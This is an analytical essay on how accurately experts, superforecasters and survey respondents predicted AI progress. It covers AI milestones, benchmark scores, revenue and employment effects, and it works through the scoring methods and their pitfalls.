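People can agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about how much progress AI has made, because some of them care mostly about its effect on the economy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that in 2025 AI was becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect powerful AI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it much later. Epoch thought the survey about 2025 largely supported him.

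Richard Hanania, a political writer, makes a similar distinction between predicting that AI will improve very fast and predicting that it will transform the world. He thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. He asks where the economic growth, job losses and changes to daily life are if AI is so much better. So far, he thinks, AI looks more like a normal technology than the start of a new era.

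The American job market in 2026 supports Hanania's point. In *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?*, McCrory (2026) asks why AI hasn't increased unemployment, even though he is head of economics at Anthropic, which has every reason to emphasise AI's effects. The Free Press, which published his essay, calls the job market remarkably stable. McCrory reports that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year in both 2024 and 2025, and that one in five American companies now uses AI somewhere in its business. He would have expected this much growth and adoption to have visibly affected jobs by now. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, adds that AI companies spent years predicting that their products would make many people economically obsolete.

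Other economic measures suggest the opposite. Forecasters who were optimistic about AI substantially underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue, which Epoch treats as a possible exception to Patel's summary. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) argues that revenue could hardly grow almost fivefold in a year unless many people found the product useful. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, struggled to find a practical use for AI at the end of 2024 but was using it for hours a day a year later.

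Both readings can be right, because revenue and employment measure different things. Revenue shows what customers will pay, including companies that are only trying AI out. Employment depends on whether employers replace people, and a tool that makes workers more productive can be very useful without putting anyone out of work. A stable job market is therefore good evidence against a forecast of mass unemployment by 2026, weaker evidence that AI isn't useful, and no evidence against a forecast of mass unemployment that gave no date.

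Cost also complicates the comparison. Wiblin reports that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before answering) came from running them longer on each problem, which is expensive. Some AI agents cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer. A record score at that price may change little in most workplaces. But the price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to reach a high score on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the same series, and a year later it could match that score for $11 per question. Over that year, a forecaster tracking what AI could do for $11 per question would have seen much faster progress than one who ignored price.

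Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's technical abilities are easier to predict than its effects on society, which depend on much more than the technology. They note that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened on the scale predicted, while the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. If they are right, a good record of forecasting benchmark results is only a limited reason to trust someone's forecasts about jobs or politics.

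Epoch points out that people often disagree about when powerful AI will arrive because they interpret benchmark results differently. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects it much sooner than Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize. An important part of their disagreement is about how much benchmarks reveal, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about when powerful AI will arrive.

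### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people were disappointed. Wiblin says a story spread, mainly among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 was a "massive failure" and showed that progress had more or less stopped. But on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 is in the middle of a trend that has been about twice as steep since April 2024 as before. Wiblin is cautious about the acceleration because there were few data points in 2022 and 2023, and because extra thinking time probably explains much of it. Even a steady rise, though, would contradict the claim that progress had stopped.

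METR's tests of the next model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, support the same conclusion. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes and called the result on trend, though the estimate had a range of 75 minutes to almost six hours.

A new model can disappoint people even when AI progress is on trend, because people compare it with the previous model and companies don't release models at regular intervals. Suppose the best score on an index rises by 12 points a year. Each new model will be 24 points better than the last if a company releases one every two years, but only 4 points better if it releases one every four months, although progress is equally fast. OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1 and o3, between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people who had last used GPT-4 were comparing GPT-5 with a much older system than people who had been using o3 were.

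The name GPT-5 probably raised expectations too. People who expected the model to be as large a step as GPT-4 could fairly say that it fell short. But to say that AI had fallen short, they would have needed an expectation of what AI would be able to do by August 2025, whatever OpenAI called its models.

Some people took the disappointment with GPT-5 as support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected this support, suggesting that anyone who came to agree with them because of GPT-5 might not have understood their argument.

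## Scoring forecasts of when AI would reach milestones

Once AI reaches a milestone, such as beating the best poker players, anyone can compare the date with the forecast. This makes milestone forecasts look easier to check than forecasts of benchmark scores, but milestones happen at different times, and for the first few years the only ones that have happened are those that came early.

Suppose a group of researchers makes forecasts for 100 milestones. They give each one a median of ten years and the same chance of happening in every year until it does. Suppose too that their probabilities are exactly right. After three years, the share of milestones that have happened will be about

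$$1 - 0.5^{3/10} \approx 0.19.$$

All 19 will have come early, on average more than eight years before their median date. A journalist who lists them could truthfully write that AI reached every one before the experts' date. Of the other 81 milestones, 50 will eventually be late, but nobody can call them late until ten years have passed.

To avoid this trap, a scorer has to include the pending milestones. The simplest way is to add up the probabilities that forecasters gave to each milestone happening by now. In the example, the total is 19, which matches the number of arrivals. If 35 had arrived, AI would have been moving faster than expected. The Brier score also works if the scorer applies it to whether each milestone, including those still pending, happened within three years. At a stated chance of 19%, the score is 0.66 for each arrival and 0.04 for each pending milestone, for an average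 of 0.15. A forecaster who had given every milestone 60% would do better on the 19 arrivals but worse overall, with an average of 0.32.

A third way is to score only milestones whose median forecast date has passed, whether or not they have happened. About half should have happened before that date. This selection is fair because the forecasters fixed the dates before anyone knew the outcomes, but in the example it leaves nothing to score until the tenth year.

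### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported on the first AI Impacts survey, which ran in May and June 2016. The 352 respondents, 21% of those contacted, had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Between 24 and 52 of them estimated when each of 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. The median estimates ranged from three years, for beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, to 43 years, for routinely proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish.

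In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) graded the forecasts six and a half years after the survey. A milestone counted as "feasible" if a laboratory could achieve it within a year, so he used the median researcher's probability that each milestone would be feasible after five and a half years. He then checked whether anyone had publicly achieved it by February 2023. He made all the rulings himself and counted ten of the 32 milestones as met. The researchers had expected about nine, based on the sum of their rough probabilities.

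If the milestones were independent, luck alone would typically move the total by about two, so ten is very close to the forecast of nine. But Levermore was unsure of his rulings, and his 90% confidence interval for the true number ran from 7 to 15. A total of 15 would mean that AI had clearly moved faster than the researchers expected.

He also calculated Brier scores, both for the actual forecasts and for versions in which he had changed all the dates.

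| Version of the 2016 forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Actual forecasts | 0.19 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

Guessing 50% for every milestone would have scored 0.25. A forecaster who knew roughly how many milestones would be reached, but not which ones, would be harder to beat. Giving all 32 the same 29% chance, the researchers' own average, would have scored about 0.22. More than half of the researchers' advantage over 50% guesses therefore came from knowing that most of the milestones would not yet have been reached.

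Levermore concluded that the researchers were fairly accurate and would have done worse if they had expected either faster or slower progress. The differences in the table partly reflect how he rounded. He used only the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and usually rounded down to the nearest one. A milestone with a median of five years counted as 50% likely. If every wait were 1.2 times as long, its median would be six years and it would count as 10% likely. If AI had reached that milestone, the penalty would jump from 0.25 to 0.81. Four jumps like this would more than explain the rise from 0.19 to 0.25. With smooth probability curves, small changes to the dates would probably have mattered less.

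The score for shuffled dates comes from a single random draw. Based on the rounded probabilities, an average shuffle would score about 0.27. The researchers therefore had some idea of which milestones would come first, but less than the table suggests. Their errors also partly cancelled out, because in Levermore's assessment AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

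### Was it "just right"?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander graded the same forecasts in June 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and decided that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later, but his table seems to show eight later ones. Three of the eight came up to a year late, and the other five, including folding laundry, were overdue when he wrote.

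Counting early and late milestones is also premature when most of the dates are still in the future. A fairer test is to split Alexander's table by forecast date. Nine milestones had a median date of 2022 or earlier, so calibrated forecasters would expect four or five of them to have come early. But none did; poker came in the year the researchers forecast, and the other eight were late. Of the remaining 23 milestones, seven had happened by June 2023. If each milestone's chance of happening stayed constant from year to year, the researchers should have expected about eight. By Alexander's own rulings, AI was roughly on schedule for the later milestones and behind schedule for the ones the researchers had thought were closest.

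Alexander was also impressed that the researchers' wider ranges, from the 10% date to the 90% date, had failed only once. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't. But by Levermore's count, the 90% date had passed for only one milestone after five and a half years, so hardly any others could have been late by that standard.

The verdict also depends on which of the survey's two question formats the dates come from. Alexander used the answers of people who named the year in which a milestone would become 50% likely. AI wrote a good high-school history essay in 2023, exactly on time by those dates. Grace and colleagues averaged the two formats and got about 2026, which would make AI three years early. The forecast for answering simple factual questions better than an expert was a year too early by Alexander's dates and about a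 year too late by the averaged ones.

Several of the rulings are open to dispute. Alexander's first table lists human-level speech transcription and turning a video into a 3D model as achieved, but the second table in the same essay lists both as unmet. He ruled that AI could play well enough to win the World Series of Poker because a program called Pluribus had beaten professionals in 2019. He mentions three judges who all agreed, but Pluribus had never entered the tournament.

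He also judged that ChatGPT could explain a machine's choice of moves in a game. The survey required this for any computer game that a machine plays well, which is very demanding. But the explanation only had to feel concise and complete to a layman, and ChatGPT's explanations can often meet that standard even when they are wrong.

By the summer of 2026, many more of the dates had passed. The researchers had given 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, so anyone scoring the survey now will have far fewer pending milestones.

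### The same milestones in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with almost identical questions. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses from authors at the same two conferences, 17% of those contacted. Alexander judged this group far more harshly than the first. By June 2023, nine milestones had happened, all earlier than the group's median forecast.

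The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so any milestone reached by June 2023 was bound to be early.

Three of the nine milestones had been met before the survey began. AI Impacts had kept them so that the questions would match those of 2016. The researchers surveyed still predicted that they were years away. For example, they expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. Perhaps they hadn't heard of Pluribus, or perhaps they read the milestone more strictly than Alexander's judges did. If they read it more strictly, the 2016 respondents may have too, and both scorings of their forecasts may count too many milestones as met.

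The other six happened within a year of the survey. If each milestone had a constant chance of happening each year, the 2022 dates imply that three or four should have happened in that time, so AI probably did move faster than these researchers expected. Alexander's "nine early, none late" makes the difference look much larger than it was. Five of the six came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months after the survey closed, so they are better treated as one large surprise than as five separate ones.

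Researchers forecasting in 2022 were also poor at predicting the order in which milestones would come. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order. He suspected that people who have no detailed model of a problem choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six, whatever year it is. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. It should have moved back by six if his explanation was right, and not at all if people had stuck to their dates.

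A third survey followed in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues found that the dates for 21 of the 32 milestones had moved earlier since 2022 and 11 had moved later, with an average change of one year earlier. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. These two changes are more similar when measured as shares of the remaining wait. Over a year had passed between the surveys, so a milestone whose date moved one year earlier was about two years closer. If that milestone had been eight years away, the wait for it fell by a quarter. The wait for high-level machine intelligence fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24.

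Neither change shows which forecasts were more accurate. The researchers surveyed in 2023 disagreed with those surveyed in 2022 about the 2040s and 2050s, and only later events can settle who was closer. A new forecast can also be worse than the one it replaces. In Alexander's tables, the forecast date for AI to write the history essay moved from 2023 in the first survey to 2025 in the second. AI wrote such an essay in 2023, so the first forecast was correct.

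The surveys also questioned different people. About 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded from two conferences to six publication venues and heard from 2,778 researchers. Grace and colleagues found that adding venues had no notable effect on opinions. A researcher's background can matter more. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. But even if their share of the sample had risen by 20 percentage points, the average date would have moved by only about two years, which is too little to explain a 13-year shift.

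### The 2024 survey and the open mathematics problem

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The details here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. AI Impacts invited 19,874 authors from the same six venues and received 2,052 answers, of which it analysed 1,580. The forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved to 2042, and the year for a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated moved to 2098.

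| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. Their researchers may have known more than others about what was coming. The results were also more than 18 months old when they appeared, so readers who thought they reflected opinion in 2026 were comparing AI with an older expectation than they realized.

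One milestone was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median date as about 2054. Researchers in the 2023 survey had put it 27 years away, at about 2050. They had therefore moved this date about four years later, while moving their date for high-level machine intelligence five years earlier.

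The 2024 dates are also hard to reconcile, since machines would do every task better than people by 2042 but not solve a famous open problem until 2054. Both dates could be right, because human mathematicians almost never solve such problems either. But they suggest that the researchers had not compared their answers, and many had no chance to, since each person forecasts only a few of the milestones. Experts who answered a more direct question disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in LEAP's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

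In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, but that nobody has formally validated the result, which could take several years. He also says that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, a claim that also comes from OpenAI. OpenAI published many of those results with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and said the others could contain errors.

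The milestone has therefore probably been met. If the Navier–Stokes proof has a gap, one of the other results might still count, because the survey gives a Millennium Prize problem only as an example. If the proof holds, the milestone may have been met a little before September 2026, because the survey asked when a laboratory could achieve it within a year, not when one did.

If the yearly chance is constant, the 2024 researchers' median of about 29 years implies a probability of about 4% that this milestone would be reached by September 2026. The outcome therefore falls at the 4th percentile of their dates, or at the 96th if a high percentile means more progress than expected. Their actual probability was perhaps even lower, because few people would think a famous problem as likely to be solved in the first year as in the twentieth.

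But people are discussing this milestone because it happened, and the same kind of selection misled the journalist in the first example. The 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks, so even calibrated forecasters should see one or two events happen that they had given a 4% chance. Mathematics may still be a real exception, since forecasters in an earlier tournament also gave AI too low a chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Showing that researchers underestimated AI in general would require scoring the whole list, including tasks such as wiring a new house, which the researchers in 2023 expected to be 17 years away.

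## Scoring forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue

A level forecast predicts a value on a set date, so every question in a contest is answered on schedule and nobody has to decide how to treat questions that are still open. But the result depends on what AI can do on that day. In a contest that began in 2021, a few days made the difference between a forecast being far too low and being too high.

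### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on four AI benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had $5,000 in prizes. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, up to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether AI could recognise actions in videos and whether it could classify images altered to fool it.

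*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) scored the first round of forecasts. On MATH, the best score had been 6.9% in 2021, the forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the best score had been 44%, the forecast was 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tail of the forecast distribution. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* adds that the forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on videos and somewhat slower on altered images, but neither result was extreme.

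The MATH result came from a single paper, about Google's Minerva system. Steinhardt says it came out on the day of the deadline, while Planned Obsolescence dates it one day earlier. The best published score until then was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had ended a few days sooner.

The longer forecasts are better evidence that the group expected too little progress. Its forecast for June 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, but AI almost reached that score three years early. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score as of the start of 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%.

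Hypermind's software may have contributed to the misses, because it limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. He thought the MATH result would very probably have stayed above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without the limit. The score AI reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

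A commenter under Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their launch. Scores on LAMBADA, for example, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter thought that even a MATH score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance, but admitted this was hindsight.

In the next round, the best scores as of June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that Hypermind's range included the MATH result, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. In July 2022 Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%. One participant suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores lowered uninformed forecasts. They had stayed out of an MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before it was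 public.

Forecasters elsewhere did much better. Steinhardt had written down his own forecasts by then, and the results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd gave similar forecasts on the same date. On the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd's median for June 2023 was 76.3% and its 25th percentile was 70.7%, so the actual score of 69.6% was somewhat lower than it expected.

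### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast dangers to humanity, tried to persuade one another and revised their answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the 38 concerned what AI could do, including one about QuALITY, a benchmark that tests the understanding of long texts.

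| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Forecasters assign almost no probability to any exact score, so the percentages for the three benchmarks are presumably the chances they gave of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the MATH result fell at the superforecasters' 91st percentile and the experts' 79th. The QuALITY result was only slightly above what the experts expected.

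The two averages, which people often quote, are of probabilities that people gave in 2022, as anyone can check by adding up the columns. You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent* wrongly describes them as retrospective estimates, in which participants said what probabilities they would have given eighteen months earlier. It also lists different tests, such as coding and graduate-level science. The timing matters because hindsight bias would probably have raised any recollected probabilities.

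The averages still exaggerate the surprise a little. The olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would first win gold, so it could resolve by 2025 only if AI won, as it did that July. Without that question, the averages are 12% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts.

Three related benchmarks are also a small sample. With the correlation of 0.6 used earlier for illustration, a calibrated group's average placement on three questions would have a standard deviation of about 0.25. The superforecasters' average placement of 0.88 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the midpoint of 0.5, and the experts' 0.70 is less than one above it. The superforecasters probably expected too little of AI, but the experts' results could easily be chance.

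Some of the experts' advantage may have come from learning about Minerva's result sooner. In the tournament's initial stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50.3%. Steinhardt thought that most of them had missed the Minerva paper, perhaps for lack of time, and that the experts may have known about it when their answers were due. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final stage, but remained below the experts.

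Experts also expected more progress in green technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, experts predicted $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. People who specialise in a technology may simply be more optimistic about it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the technology does well.

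Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly at the 3rd percentile. Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, making it slightly better than assuming no change but not better than continuing the trend.

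The institute had hoped to learn whether people with accurate short-run forecasts held different views about long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero and not statistically significant. Neither people who think an AI catastrophe is likely nor those who think it unlikely can therefore claim support from the more accurate participants. However, accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, which was too rough a measure to rule out a weak link.

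### AI Digest's survey of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, mainly through social media and the website's newsletter (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The respondents were unusual in that half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that its effects would be extremely bad. If they underestimated AI, the general public probably did too.

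Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column of the table shows how many of these ranges did contain it.

| Quantity | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
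| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly the share that should have. Carlini's respondents, whose ranges often didn't overlap, were much more overconfident. But fewer than half of those who answered each benchmark question gave a valid range, and those who did may be better forecasters. Also, the OSWorld figure may refer to the earlier result of 66.3%.

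The RE-Bench match is less exact than it looks. On this benchmark, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of a human expert solution. The result is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks other leading systems might have scored higher if tested. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, the average estimated maximum across the seven tasks.

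### One median from two groups

The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the result of 40.7%, but it combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3. The announcement raised the best known score from 2% to about 24%, and AI Digest then updated the figures it gave to respondents. Epoch AI reports that the median before the announcement was around 30% below the result and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. These are probably percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's 24% was already above the earlier group's median for the end of 2025. If so, the two medians were roughly 11% and 51%.

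People who answered before the announcement expected far too little progress, and those who answered afterwards expected somewhat too much. The overall median was accurate only because the survey happened to combine the two groups in the right proportion. If it had closed in mid-December, its FrontierMath forecast would have been one of its least accurate. The announcement was a fair reason to forecast more progress, but many people apparently expected progress to continue as fast as the sudden jump.

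### Revenue and outdated starting points

Respondents underestimated revenue the most. They were asked to forecast annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Epoch AI considered whether they had confused this with the year's total, but found little sign of it. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the total.

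The starting figure was a bigger problem. The $4.7 billion given to respondents included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the old figure, and the same growth from the newer one would have given about $22 billion. Measured in doublings, the outdated figure can explain roughly half of the miss. The other half is due to revenue growing by a factor of about 4.8 rather than 3.4.

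This assumes that respondents multiplied the figure they were given. Many did mention growth of two to three times a year. But Binksmith and colleagues had also shown them OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, and the August figure would have mattered less to anyone who started from that projection.

The survey also understated the best Cybench score, giving it as 35% when the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The organisers learned of that result only later. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have put their forecast at 72%, which would have been 10 points off instead of 20.

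### Risk, public concern and timelines

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the rating for acting autonomously would. Both happened. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, which Epoch AI counts as having happened too. Epoch AI says many respondents had not expected AI to give non-experts meaningful help.

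That ruling is debatable. OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the following month that the weapons question could no longer be resolved. If that question counts, the three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as the score for forecasting 50% each time. If it doesn't count, the other two average 0.14.

Forecasters most clearly overestimated public concern. Gallup, a polling company, regularly asks Americans to name their country's most important problem. Forecasters expected the share naming computers or advancing technology to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, the same share that then named crime or education. It reached only about 0.6%. Some had expected job losses and safety fears to push it above 5%. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a round number without much thought. The question is also a narrow measure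 of concern, since someone who fears losing a job to AI may name unemployment instead.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group's average score was 0.07 higher, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and a gap of at least that size would arise by chance 39% of the time. Ninety per cent of all respondents expected such AI by 2040, so the two groups were not very different, and most of the later group still had short timelines by most standards.

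Forecasters with shorter timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores. This would have helped them on Cybench and OSWorld, where AI scored above the median forecast, and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored below. With only five related questions, errors in opposite directions could easily hide a real difference in skill. Two people's timelines can also differ, as Lifland's and Erdil's do, even if their benchmark forecasts are the same.

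### LEAP's forecasts

The institute's monthly panel, LEAP, has made forecasts since 2025, and results are now coming in. The most striking case is FrontierMath. Todd, who took part in the panel, reports a best score of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. The second figure must be for the corrected problems. Even so, AI passed both the experts' median forecast for 2030 (75%) and the public's (50%) more than three years early.

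The outcome on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming, is less clear. According to Todd, AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast in each of the three groups. But the benchmark has easy, medium and hard problems, and leading systems score very differently on each set, so the panel was badly wrong only if the 53% refers to the same problems it was forecasting.

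AI use at work is also hard to score, because panelists started from an outdated figure. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. But their starting point was LEAP's outdated figure of 2% instead of about 4.1%. If all these figures measure the same thing, panelists expected use to double and it grew by only about 40%, even though it ended above their forecast.

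Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

In its survey wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success. The longest such horizon reported when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for 8 hours |
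|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median forecast. The year will end below the other two medians only if no later system improves on Mythos by more than about 10% to 13% in the remaining seven-plus months. METR's measurement error is much larger than that, so a result slightly above or below 3.4 hours wouldn't show much about the forecasts' accuracy. But the Forecasting Research Institute had asked for a year-end figure, and most of the expected growth came within three weeks.

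The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Their forecast for the end of 2026 implies that the time horizon will more than double in about eight months. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes slightly more than one further doubling, which at that rate would happen in autumn 2027. Their median date of 2030 therefore suggests that they expected a sharp slowdown or gave little thought to how the two answers were related. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is more consistent with the rate they expected in the short term. In 2022 superforecasters had been more cautious than the experts about AI benchmarks, but in this survey they expected slightly faster progress than the experts did.

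### Why the groups were wrong

Forecasters most often underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, cybersecurity and using a computer, and how quickly revenue would grow. They were about right on RE-Bench, and Todd adds that most correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, AI's resistance to altered images, and public concern.

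One possible explanation for the benchmark errors is that people add the same number of points each year, while scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. People would therefore forecast too little progress on benchmarks with low scores and too much on those with high scores. The table lists nine forecasts by starting score, with a plus sign where AI did better than the median forecast.

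| Forecast | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, before o3 | 2% | About 11% | 40.7% | +30 |
| MATH, Hypermind, 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | +38 |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | About 51% | 40.7% | −10 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +13 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| MMLU, Hypermind, 2022 | 44% | 57.1% | 68% | +11 |
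| MATH, Metaculus, 2023 | 50.3% | 76.3% | 69.6% | −7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7 |
| MMLU, Hypermind, 2023 | 68% | 72.5% | 86.4% | +14 |

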